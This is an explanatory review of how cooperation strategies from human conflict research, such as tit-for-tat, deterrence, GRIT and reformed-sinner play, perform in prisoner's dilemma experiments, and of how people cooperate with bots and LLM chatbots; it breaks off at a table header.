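# How cooperation strategies from human conflict perform in interactions between AI agents and humans

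## What are these strategies, and what counts as success?

Cooperation strategies are rules that one party to a conflict follows to get the other to cooperate. The party can respond in kind, threaten punishment, make the first concession, or switch from hostility to cooperation. Psychologists and game theorists began testing these strategies in the laboratory during the Cold War, with nuclear powers in mind. Much of the evidence comes from simple games played for points or money, because the experimenter can set what each side stands to gain and count what each side does.

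The early experiments assumed that the party to win over was a person. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from text to converse and choose actions) now negotiate, give advice and handle customer service, and some AI systems deal with one another. How well the old strategies carry over to these interactions depends on the exact rule a party follows and on the definition of success.

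### The two games

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which studied game theory for possible use in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the story of the two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player receives R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator S (the "sucker" payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most authors also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

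*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), an experiment with people and a chatbot, uses the payoffs T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. Defecting earns 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore always the better move in a single round, but if both players defect, each earns 17 instead of the 30 they would have earned by both cooperating.

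In the public goods game, contributing benefits the group but returns less to the contributor than they put in. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they put into a common pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each token returns only 0.4 to its giver. If all four give everything, each ends with 16; if nobody gives, each keeps 10. A free rider who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 22, and the other three end with 12 each. Retaliation is clumsy in this game because a player who withholds a contribution to punish the free rider also hurts the two who cooperated.

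### What repetition changes

If the players know how many rounds there will be, the reasoning for defecting in a single round applies again. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. People do not play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. To avoid a known last round, experimenters set a continuation probability, which is the chance after each round that another follows.

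Take a partner who uses grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for good. Write δ for the continuation probability. Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ) on average. A player who defects at once, and keeps defecting, gets T in the first round and P in every round after it, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

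With the payoffs above, the threshold is 7/20, or 0.35. At a continuation probability of 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average. Steady cooperation is then worth 150, and immediate, permanent defection is worth 105 (37 in the first round and 68 afterwards).

A milder partner, who plays tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), can produce the same result. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, gives the condition that δ must be at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). The second term ensures that a player can't gain by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Here it is 0.23, so the threshold stays at 0.35.

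None of this guarantees cooperation. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing alone, so that outcome is stable too. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. For example, a player at δ = 0.8 might think the partner is either a permanent defector or a user of grim trigger. Compared with always defecting, a player who opens with cooperation and defects for good once the partner does will earn 17 less against the defector (68 instead of 85) and 45 more against grim trigger (150 instead of 105). Opening with cooperation does at least as well on average if the chance of meeting grim trigger is at least 17/62, about 27%. On this account, a strategy induces cooperation by raising the other side's expectation of cooperation above a threshold like this one. The calculation requires payoffs, memory and a forecast, but not guilt, fear or anger, though people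 may feel those as well.

### Four families of strategy

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Tit-for-tat is the simplest version, but it is known to handle mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting. With any constant error rate below one half, the pair's average payoff falls to that of two players who choose at random, which here is 21 a round instead of 30.

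Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by cooperating anyway, with a fixed probability, after the other player defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a formula for how often to forgive without letting stingier players profit, the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). It gives 0.65 at these payoffs, against one third at the values Axelrod used (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). Win-stay lose-shift cooperates first, then repeats its last move if it earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. After one accidental defection, two such players both defect for a round and then both return to cooperation. Against a permanent defector, however, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every other round and gets nothing for it.

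Grim trigger is the harshest of the conditional strategies and in theory the strongest, since it sustains cooperation under the least favourable conditions. But Axelrod recalls that it came 52nd of 62 entries in his second tournament, and last among the 39 that never defected first. Opponents tried a defection to see what would happen, and grim trigger then defected for the rest of the game. It had no way to warn them beforehand.

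Deterrence means preventing an unwanted act by credibly threatening to punish it. Unlike plain retaliation, it requires announcing the threat in advance. A machine using this strategy announces that it will answer any defection by defecting in the next two rounds, does so every time, and otherwise cooperates. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 7 from the defection but loses an average of 43 over the next two rounds (at δ = 0.8). Under tit-for-tat, the average later loss is 24.

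The prisoner's dilemma is of limited use for studying threats because defection is its only hostile move and has to serve as both self-protection and punishment. In *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (1966), the psychologist Morton Deutsch used a richer game in which a player could also threaten, attack, defend or give something away. This let him distinguish a deterrent strategy, which answered uncooperative acts with threats and answered attacks with counterattacks, from a nonpunitive one, which answered both with self-protection only.

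Conciliation means making a cooperative move before the other side has earned it. Unconditional cooperation, the extreme case, means cooperating in every round regardless of what the other side does. Deutsch's "turn the other cheek" strategy went further and rewarded attacks.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more guarded strategy called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). One side announces and makes small, unilateral concessions that invite a response, while keeping the ability to retaliate. The concessions grow if the other side reciprocates, according to an article in Common Dreams (2022). GRIT needs concessions of different sizes, so it does not fit a game with only two moves. For illustration, a program with ten units to give each round could announce and give 2, then raise the gift by 2 after each cooperative reply. If the other side met a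 gift with defection, the program would give nothing for one round, then start again at 2 without waiting for amends.

In a reformed sinner strategy, a player competes at first and then switches to cooperation, so the other side judges the change against the player's earlier behavior. Deutsch's accomplice threatened and attacked for 15 trials, disarmed on the 16th, and then either turned the other cheek or played the nonpunitive strategy. Harford and Solomon (1967), in *"Reformed Sinner" and "Lapsed Saint" Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, used the same label in that simpler game. The strategy combines a hostile opening with another rule, and the choice of the second rule matters. Deutsch (1967), in the next annual report on *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*, gave the lack of a deterrent version of the reformed sinner strategy as one reason for repeating the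 experiment.

In this example, an opponent cooperates (C), defects (D) twice, and then cooperates three times. The table shows each rule's reply in each round and both sides' points under the payoffs above. The reformed sinner is hostile for the first three rounds here, then cooperates unconditionally.

| Strategy | Reply to C D D C C C | Own points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D D C C | 144 | 144 |
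| Generous tit-for-tat | C C ? ? C C (each ? is D with probability 0.35) | 128 on average | 177 on average |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C C D C C C | 137 | 174 |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D D | 158 | 84 |
| Deterrence, two-round punishment | C C D D D C | 151 | 114 |
| Unconditional cooperation | C C C C C C | 120 | 194 |
| GRIT, units given out of ten | 2 4 0 2 4 6 | n/a | n/a |
| Reformed sinner | D D D C C C | 161 | 124 |

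The harsh rules look effective only because this opponent's moves are fixed. A real opponent might well stop cooperating with a partner who had defected three times in a row. We can also tell tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and unconditional cooperation apart from their moves only because of the opponent's two defections. If the opponent had cooperated throughout, all four would have cooperated in every round.

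### Who is playing

The research uses three kinds of artificial player, and the strategies cannot influence them all in the same way. A programmed partner follows a fixed rule set by the experimenter. Researchers can use it to test how a strategy affects whoever faces it. It is less interesting as the target of a strategy, because the rule already determines its responses. Conciliation, for example, cannot win over a program that always defects.

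A reinforcement learner starts without a rule, tries out moves, and comes to favour those that earn higher rewards. Q-learning, a common method, continually updates an estimate of the value of each move in each situation. A verbal threat has no effect on such a program unless the designer makes messages part of its input. Punishment deters it through training, because it has to defect and be punished, probably many times, before its estimates change.

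An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions or writes messages in an interaction. It receives the rules and the history as text, so an announcement or the wording of its instructions can affect its next move. Different kinds of agents can also play each other. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) directly tests whether an LLM agent forgives by having GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma against a program that defects once and then cooperates.

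It also matters who is playing whom. When a person plays an AI, either one may be applying the strategy, and evidence that an AI's tit-for-tat gets people to cooperate does not show that a person's tit-for-tat gets the AI to cooperate. When AI agents play each other, any human motives can enter only through what the models learned from human writing or what their designers built in. In mixed groups of several people and several AI agents, a player often meets partners it has no history with, so it cannot use direct reciprocity. It can then rely only on indirect reciprocity, which means using a partner's reputation to treat it according to how it has treated others.

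The older studies complicate this scheme because people in them were, in effect, already responding to something close to a machine. Deutsch's subjects believed they were playing another person, but the accomplice they played followed a script, and Deutsch automated the procedure almost completely for the repeat experiment. In most experiments with AI, the new element is that people know they are responding to a machine.

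### Four measures of success

The obvious measure of success is the partner's cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates. Studies do not always report the same rate. Anwar and Georgalos found that when participants could not talk to the AI, they cooperated in 49% of rounds, and both sides cooperated in 45%. The second figure is lower because it excludes rounds in which the participant cooperated but the AI defected.

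Joint payoff, the sum of what both sides earn, can rise while the partner's cooperation rate stays at zero. At the example payoffs, two defectors earn a total of 34 per round. If one switches to unconditional cooperation while the other keeps defecting, the total rises to 37, but the defector gets all of it. An experimenter who looked only at joint payoff would record this as an improvement.

Ranking strategies by their own payoff gives a different order again, which depends on whether one compares that payoff with the partner's or with what other strategies would have earned. A tit-for-tat player never finishes a match ahead of the partner, since the rule allows a defection only in reply to one. But tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments on its total score across many opponents. That success depended heavily on which other strategies had entered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports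 that tit-for-tat came 14th of 50 in a later tournament close to Axelrod's design.

The last measure is whether cooperation continues once the pressure ends. A threat may keep a partner's cooperation rate high while it is in force but have no effect afterward. Experimenters can distinguish compliance from lasting change only if they withdraw the threat or reward and keep measuring cooperation. Lasting change is harder to study with an AI partner because its memory may end with the game. Anwar and Georgalos reset their chatbot before each new game, so only the human could carry trust or a grievance from one game to the next.

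## What did the strategies achieve between people?

People in the early experiments cooperated most with a partner who returned their cooperation and made hostility unprofitable without retaliating harshly. Many of them exploited a partner who was kind no matter how they behaved. Much of the evidence comes from the research programme Morton Deutsch directed at Teachers College, Columbia University, in the 1960s under a contract with the US Office of Naval Research.

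### Deutsch's experiments

Deutsch and his colleagues Yakov Epstein, Donnah Canavan and Peter Gumpert compared five strategies for winning over someone who does not cooperate at first. The strategies differed mainly in how a scripted accomplice responded to hostility.

Deutsch had his accomplice follow one of five strategies. The accomplice turned the other cheek, protected himself without hitting back (nonpunitive), used threats and counterattacks (deterrent), or started out hostile and then reformed in one of two ways. In all five conditions, he met cooperation with cooperation once any hostile opening was over.

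Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (1967), report that subjects cooperated more with the nonpunitive accomplice than with the punitive or altruistic ones. Deutsch's explanation was that the best strategy neither returns hostility nor rewards it, because self-protection denies the attacker what he hoped to gain without giving him a new reason to retaliate.

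This first result was open to doubt. The team had to discard many subjects who cooperated so readily that they never saw how the accomplice answered hostility, so the ranking describes the less cooperative people. Men and women were also unevenly spread across the conditions. Finally, the results matched Deutsch's expectations so closely that he worried the experimenters might have influenced them, so he automated the procedure when he repeated the experiment.

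Men and women differed little, and the second set of results was very similar to the first, except that turning the other cheek after a hostile start drew less cooperation. The success of that strategy is therefore the least secure of Deutsch's findings. By late 1967 his group was collecting data on whether the strategies work equally well for a party with less or more power than its opponent. The question matters particularly for the nonpunitive strategy, because a player too weak to protect himself can't stop an opponent from gaining by hostility.

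### Tit-for-tat against unconditional kindness

Deutsch's game had too many moves for a clean test of simple reciprocity. Keiffer and Deutsch ran that test in the prisoner's dilemma, with 192 people from Teachers College and the New York actors' union. Each subject played four series of 30 trials. In three series the partner was a program that always cooperated, played tit-for-tat or always defected, and in the remaining series it was another subject. The experimenters told subjects that they would play a new person in every series.

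They also varied how they presented the game. In the ordinary version, each player gained 10 cents if both cooperated and lost 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 and the cooperator lost 20. Three "decomposed" versions kept these payoffs but listed separately what each choice did to the chooser and to the other player. In version C, for example, cooperating gave the chooser 10 cents and the other player nothing, while defecting gave the chooser 20 and took 30 from the other player. If both cooperated, each still gained 10.

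The series turned out to affect one another, so Keiffer and Deutsch analysed only the first 30 trials. This left six subjects, or six groups, for each combination of game and strategy. The table gives the average number of cooperative choices out of 30.

| Form of the game | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, ordinary version | 17.2 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
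| Three players | 16.0 | 17.8 | 9.6 |
| Two groups of three | 10.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| Decomposed version A | 5.7 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Decomposed version B | 8.5 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Decomposed version C | 26.2 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

Tit-for-tat did better than unconditional kindness in every version except C. In versions A and B, subjects cooperated even less with the unconditionally kind partner than with the one who always defected, though with six people per cell, the difference could easily be due to chance.

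Keiffer and Deutsch explained the pattern by what subjects learned from each program. A partner who always cooperates rewards whatever the subject does, so someone who begins by defecting has no reason to stop. In the ordinary game, the number of times a subject cooperated with this partner ranged from one to all 30. Tit-for-tat rewards only cooperation. Five of the six subjects who played against it in the ordinary game cooperated at least 19 times, and the sixth cooperated only once.

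The subjects also wrote down what they expected the partner to do on each trial. They expected the most cooperation from the partner who always cooperated, but except in version C, they also exploited this partner the most, defecting while expecting cooperation. The threshold calculation in the previous section assumed a partner who would punish defection. Without the prospect of punishment, firmly expecting cooperation gives a player a reason to defect.

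Version C may be an exception because defecting looked so greedy in it, earning the chooser 10 extra cents and costing the other player 30. Keiffer and Deutsch suggested that greed seemed out of line when a partner kept cooperating but acceptable when a tit-for-tat partner defected in return, though they admitted that they had no data to support this. The result is still a reason not to treat any ranking of strategies as fixed, because the same payoffs in a different layout reversed this one.

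Other laboratories found a smaller advantage for tit-for-tat. *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes* (Santa-Barbara, 1971) reviews the early experiments and reports that subjects cooperated in 39% to 56% of rounds with a partner who always cooperated, and in 59% to 88% with a partner who matched their move. However, the matching partners knew the subject's choice before making their own and copied it in the same round. This removes the dilemma, because only mutual cooperation or mutual defection can occur, and mutual cooperation has the higher payoff.

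True tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, did less well. In one experiment, men cooperated in 56% of the last 20 rounds and women in 47%. In two others, cooperation averaged 65% over the last 30 rounds and 52% over 120 rounds. These rates overlap with those for unconditional kindness. In the first experiment, a fifth of the subjects took turns exploiting and being exploited, and later said they thought they had been cooperating.

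### How much retaliation?

If kindness fails because people can exploit it without penalty, some retaliation should help. Gruder and Duslak (1973), in *Elicitation of Cooperation by Retaliatory and Nonretaliatory Strategies in a Mixed-Motive Game*, criticized earlier studies for confounding the pacifist and retaliatory strategies they meant to compare. They gave subjects an opponent who did not retaliate, retaliated a little or retaliated a lot. The mildly retaliatory opponent drew the most cooperation, followed by the harsh one and then the pacifist. The gaps widened as the game went on, which is consistent with people learning what they could get away with.

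This need not contradict Deutsch, whose most successful accomplice never punished anyone but did defend himself, so attacking him brought no gain. He therefore wasn't a pacifist in Gruder and Duslak's sense. In a game with only two moves, the other side may well mistake self-protection for retaliation. Both experiments fit the view that hostility must bring no gain and that any harm beyond what that requires is counterproductive, though neither establishes how much harm is required.

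Gerald Shure and colleagues ran a harder test of pacifism in 1965. In their bargaining game, as Santa-Barbara describes it, each player could give the other an electric shock. The pacifist, again an accomplice, openly gave up his shocks, asked for an equal share on moral grounds and refused to back down when the subject tried to dominate him. Subjects used their shocks against him to get their way, even when they learned that he was a Quaker committed to nonviolence.

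Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist at Harvard, and his colleagues tested costly punishment in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by adding a third option, which let players pay to make their partner lose money. The 104 participants knew that each round had a 0.75 chance of leading to another. According to Jiang's news report, *Punishment Not a Succesful Play*, the researchers concluded that costly punishment was not an effective strategy. This result does not count against tit-for-tat, because players using it withhold cooperation but do not pay to do further harm.

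Under GRIT, Osgood's plan of announced unilateral concessions, the side making the concessions keeps its ability to retaliate. Shure's pacifist accomplice failed by giving up retaliation, so the failure of unconditional kindness is weak evidence against GRIT. Gruder and Duslak's result even favours keeping the ability to retaliate, although their opponents did not announce a series of growing concessions.

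A 1959 experiment by Loomis offers some evidence about the announcements. Subjects played with a cooperative accomplice and either sent or received notes, which could cover expectations, intentions, retaliation and how to restore good relations afterward. The more of these the notes covered, the more the subjects cooperated. But those who received notes exploited the accomplice more often than those who sent them. The promises seem to have committed only the people who wrote them. For GRIT, this suggests that an announcement may clarify a concession but will not by itself oblige the other side to return it.

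Santa-Barbara's own experiments came closer to Osgood's idea, although he was not testing it. He let real pairs play each other until their behavior settled down, then examined their earlier moves. In the pairs that ended up cooperating, one member had cooperated noticeably more often than the other early on, while still retaliating against defections. He called this cautious trust. In the pairs that ended in conflict, players had sent the wrong signals, lacked firmness, or both. Because the players chose their own strategies, the differences could partly reflect the kind of people who chose each one, but Santa-Barbara argued that strategy mattered more than personality.

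### Kindness after a hostile start

A hostile opening might make later kindness more convincing, because the subject has already seen that the partner can fight, or it might leave the subject too suspicious to respond. The experiments partly support both possibilities.

Alvin Scodel had a partner defect for 10 rounds and then cooperate for 40. According to Santa-Barbara's review, subjects cooperated in 34% of the first 10 rounds. After the partner began cooperating, about half of the subjects became cooperative and the rest did not, so an average over the whole group describes hardly any of them.

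Bixenstine and Wilson changed the partner's behavior twice over 200 rounds. When he went from 5% cooperation to 95% and back, subjects tended to follow him, but they cooperated less than half the time even when he was kindest. They also tried the opposite order, which resembles the "lapsed saint", a partner whose early kindness does not last, which Harford and Solomon compared with the reformed sinner in 1967. Subjects exploited the kind partner until he turned hostile. When he became kind again, they cooperated more, but still in under half of the rounds.

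Paul Swingle varied the length of the hostile period from 5 to 40 rounds before the partner switched to cooperating 95% of the time. In general, the longer the hostility had lasted, the less the subjects defected afterward. This is the clearest sign that a partner's bad record can have a benefit, but the benefit was limited, since no group cooperated in more than half of the rounds. An earlier experiment by Swingle and Coady, with 50 rounds of hostility, found that such a switch had no average effect, though subjects' responses became more varied.

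The partners in these experiments changed how often they cooperated but gave no sign that they meant to change. Deutsch's accomplice, by contrast, visibly disarmed, which may have made his reform easier to recognise. The reformed partners also became almost unconditionally cooperative, so subjects could exploit them as they would any other cooperative partner. This may be the weakness of turning the other cheek after a hostile start. The nonpunitive version let the accomplice stop attacking without becoming easy to exploit, and nothing in the automated experiment is a reason to revise Deutsch's finding on that version.

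### The motives the researchers proposed

Trust, meaning the expectation that the other side will cooperate, has the most direct support. In a separate study, Deutsch compared subjects' choices with their predictions of their partner's next move. After mutual cooperation, subjects cooperated 77% of the time if they expected their partner to cooperate again and 32% of the time if they expected defection. After mutual defection, the figures were 30% and 16%. Knowing what a subject expected generally improved predictions of their next choice more than knowing either player's last move. It is less clear whether the expectations caused the choices, because people who have decided to defect may also assume that their partner will.

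Much of this behavior requires no emotion. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* examines a repeated game in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. A second mover who cooperates in earlier rounds but always defects in the last one must have been cooperating for future gains. Most of the cooperation was of this kind. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies*, subjects who faced a computer also cooperated more or less depending on its strategy, as self-interested players would. But a hint about that strategy made them more cooperative even when cooperation cost them money.

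Deterrence relies on fear of loss, but a larger possible loss does not always produce more cooperation. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah studied this in chicken, a game like the prisoner's dilemma except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. They raised the cost of mutual defection from 3 points to 40. Santa-Barbara reports that mutual cooperation was lowest, and mutual defection most common, at intermediate costs. The proposed explanation is that at these costs players expect the other side to be too frightened to retaliate, but are not too frightened to risk defecting themselves. When the cost was very high, players who had just suffered a defection cooperated again as much as 66% of the time, compared with 29% to 45% in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the payoffs. Santa-Barbara calls such cooperation forgiveness in the prisoner's dilemma but appeasement in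 chicken, because the player in chicken gives way for fear of something worse.

Guilt played the largest part in Epstein's work on helping. He and Harvey Hornstein argued that people who break a norm they believe in feel tense because they think they deserve punishment. A penalty relieves that tension and frees them to go on behaving badly. In their first experiment, people helped less when they expected punishment for refusing, which fitted the theory. But the victim was also the punisher, so the subjects might have disliked him or tried to save face by refusing to give in to a threat.

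Epstein tried to rule this out with 60 new subjects. Each could either earn 20 cents and let another person receive an electric shock, or give up the money to prevent the shock. A third person administered the punishment, a loud tone. Subjects who liked the potential victim made an average of 10.0 generous choices when they expected the tone and 4.8 when they did not, the reverse of what the theory predicted. Subjects who disliked the victim averaged 6.6 when they expected the tone and 11.5 when they did not. When Epstein gave subjects no information about the victim's opinions, the penalty made no difference. Deutsch reports that the data confirmed neither hypothesis.

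Epstein later proposed that subjects who liked the victim thought him clever enough to take turns earning the money, and chose selfishly at first to suggest this. When he didn't respond, Epstein argued, those who had escaped punishment justified themselves by thinking less of him. Epstein devised this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. Punished subjects considered the punisher less ethical, less intelligent and less cooperative than subjects who escaped punishment did. A penalty may therefore reduce goodwill toward the punisher even where it secures good behavior.

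Another study in Deutsch's programme tested for a sense of responsibility. His team expected people to give in more readily to a threat against an innocent third person than to a threat against themselves, but the participants did not.

Saving face appears again in an experiment Swingle ran in Montreal in 1969. After successfully exploiting an opponent, subjects were generally more willing to return to cooperation if Swingle guaranteed that the opponent would never learn who they were. Santa-Barbara suggests that people find it easier to repent when nobody can hold it against them. But French Canadians who thought they were playing an English Canadian repented most when they expected to meet their opponent afterward.

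The evidence for anger is weaker. Santa-Barbara conjectured that being exploited while trying to cooperate may make conflict escalate more fiercely than open hostility from the start would. That would help explain why people punish defectors even when they lose by doing so.

### The program behind the partner

In most of these experiments, as in Deutsch's, the supposed partner was a script or a program, so only the subject was free to change. This lets researchers attribute a difference in cooperation to the strategy, because everything else about the partner stays the same. But it doesn't show how the partner might change in a real conflict, where a person who turns the other cheek might lose patience and one who relies on deterrence might back down. When both partners in Keiffer and Deutsch's ordinary two-player game were real people, subjects cooperated in 11.8 of 30 rounds on average,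 compared with 21.7 against tit-for-tat. Across all six forms of the game, though, the difference was not significant.

The small stakes are another limitation. Deutsch found that people cooperated an average of 6.3 times in a 20-round game when playing for real dollars and 9.2 times when the dollars were imaginary. The amount of real money made no significant difference. A strategy that succeeds when people play for points may therefore meet more resistance when they have something to lose.

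Subjects' behavior also depended on who they thought their partner was. In Swingle's Montreal experiment, subjects played against a program that copied their last move 90% of the time. Swingle told some that their partner was an English Canadian and others that it was a French Canadian. Over 100 rounds, subjects became more forgiving toward the supposed French Canadian and less forgiving toward the supposed English Canadian. Overall cooperation rates did not differ, so counting only cooperative moves would not have revealed the effect.

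In *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, O'Grady found that men cooperated more with a partner they believed to be human than with one they believed to be a machine. In the more recent *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) instead told subjects truthfully that they were playing a computer programmed to use grim trigger, to remove any doubt about the partner's strategy and any concern for its welfare.

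## Do people reciprocate when they know their partner is an AI?

People return cooperation from a partner they know is an AI, but in many experiments they cooperate with it less than with a person who behaves the same way. Researchers call this shortfall the machine penalty. O'Grady found it among men in the early experiment described above. More recent results conflict on when the penalty appears, and some experiments show no penalty.

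### The machine penalty

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reports that studies have repeatedly found people cooperate less with artificial partners than with other people. It cites *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies on how people respond to artificial agents and to one another.

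People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they feel no need to return the favour even if they expect it to cooperate. Yasseri and colleagues argue that responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate are separate parts of cooperation. They also cite reports that people feel less guilty about exploiting a machine, which would suggest a weaker sense of obligation.

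*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) gives more direct evidence, because participants both chose a move and predicted their partner's. Of the defections against a human partner, 70.5% came from people who expected the partner to defect, and 29.5% from people who expected cooperation and exploited it. Exploitation made up a larger share of the defections against an AI. Yet Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) note in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* that cooperation rates in this experiment did not differ significantly between human and AI partners. Counting only the moves would therefore have missed the difference in people's reasons for defecting.

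The penalty is milder in driving. *To cooperate or not to cooperate* (2026), a meta-analysis of 24 articles with 5,778 participants, found that people drive less cooperatively around autonomous vehicles than around human-driven ones. The difference was small (0.19 standard deviations, 95% CI 0.07 to 0.31). More recent studies found more cooperation, possibly because people are getting used to autonomous vehicles, though studies from different years may also differ in other ways.

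### Telling people that their partner is a bot

To measure the penalty properly, an experimenter has to separate what a partner is from what people believe it is. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) did this in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. They correctly told about half of the participants which kind of partner they had, and told the rest the opposite.

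The bot used S++, a learning algorithm that switches between ready-made strategies. It keeps a strategy as long as its earnings meet a target and tries others when they fall short. In practice, it rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with other people, mainly because the bot kept cooperation steady while cooperation between people declined during the game. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which cancelled out the bot's advantage. The bot got more cooperation than a real person only when it passed for one. When people knew it was a bot, they cooperated with it less than with other people until late in the game, when cooperation between people had fallen to the same level.

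Whether the partner was labeled a bot or a person made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with supposed bots than with supposed people who had made the same moves. They still reciprocated with supposed bots, and in the analysis of the second round, the coefficient for the partner's opening move was about twice that for the label (0.98 and 0.47).

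The gap lasted all 50 rounds, which might seem long enough for a cooperative partner to correct such a prejudice. The bot's design may have contributed. S++ had an earnings target that started at the payoff for mutual cooperation and fell as people defected, and a lower target makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell furthest when people knew they were playing a bot, so their initial reluctance to cooperate could have made the bot less cooperative in turn. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also cooperated less with a human partner they thought was a bot.

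Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then told another 190 people that they were playing a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved almost exactly like those who knew about the bot but had received no advice.

### Messages from a hidden machine

S++ did not reliably establish cooperation with people. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues suspected this was because it can't send or answer messages, so *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) introduced S#, a version that can do both. S# calculates what each of its strategies could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its target. It gives priority to the remaining strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal. It then announces its plans using a fixed list of 19 statements, including threats and praise.

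In the final experiment, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, either with one another or with S#. Without messages, both kinds of pair rarely settled into cooperation. Messages doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation in both. S# used more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and less praise.

Anwar and Georgalos, whose chatbot experiment is described below, suggest from this result that the ability to communicate may be what machines need to reach human levels of cooperation. But Crandall and colleagues hid the partner's identity, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. The experiment shows that a machine can win cooperation through messages, but it did not test how people would have responded to the same messages if they had known a machine sent them.

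### Talking to a known AI

Anwar and Georgalos told their 234 participants that their partner was an AI chatbot powered by a large language model. The model was GPT-5.2. Each participant played seven matches (separate repeated games) with the same payoffs as in the earlier examples. After each round, the match had a 0.8 probability of continuing. Participants earned 8 pence for each point they scored in one randomly chosen match.

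In three of the four treatments, the partner was the AI. Participants could not chat with it in the first, could chat once before each match in the second, and could chat before every round in the third. In the fourth, they chatted with another participant before every round.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both sides cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
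| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| AI, one chat before each match | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

A single chat raised participants' cooperation from 49% to 84%, and further chats added less than one percentage point. The increase appeared in the first round of each match and persisted in the last three matches. It came from the participants, since the chatbot cooperated in the first round about 90% of the time or more in every treatment, including the one without chat.

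With chat before every round, people cooperated somewhat more with the AI than with another person. The 8.4-point gap was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. This comparison showed no sign of a machine penalty, but the two treatments differed in more than the partner. The AI sessions took place in Lancaster and allowed 120 seconds for each chat, to make up for the chatbot's delays, while the human sessions took place in Birmingham and allowed 40. Anwar and Georgalos did not expect the location to matter, because both laboratories drew on similar groups of students.

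A more serious gap in the design is that no participants played another person without chat, so the experiment can't show whether conversation removed a machine penalty or there was no penalty in the first place.

To fill this gap, Anwar and Georgalos turned to an earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, which used the same payoffs and continuation probability with human partners. When those participants could not chat, they cooperated in only 26% of rounds. The rate with a silent AI was almost twice as high, but Anwar and Georgalos rightly warn against comparing the two directly. Dvorak and Fehrler deliberately made one signal in ten misreport a player's move, and the false signals also affected the payoffs. This makes cooperation riskier and raises the threshold for opening with cooperation from the 27% calculated earlier to 40%.

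They still call the comparison consistent with a machine penalty, because many of their participants defected against an AI that had opened cooperatively. This is weak evidence, since Keiffer and Deutsch's subjects also defected against a cooperative partner they believed to be human.

### Which strategies did people use?

Anwar and Georgalos estimated how many people followed each of six strategies. Their method assumes that each person follows one rule but makes the opposite move by mistake with some probability, γ. If a person's moves agree with a rule in m rounds and depart from it in n, the probability of those moves under that rule is

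(1 − γ)^m × γ^n.

The method finds the mix of rules and the error rate that make everyone's moves most likely. The table gives the estimated percentage of participants using each rule.

| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
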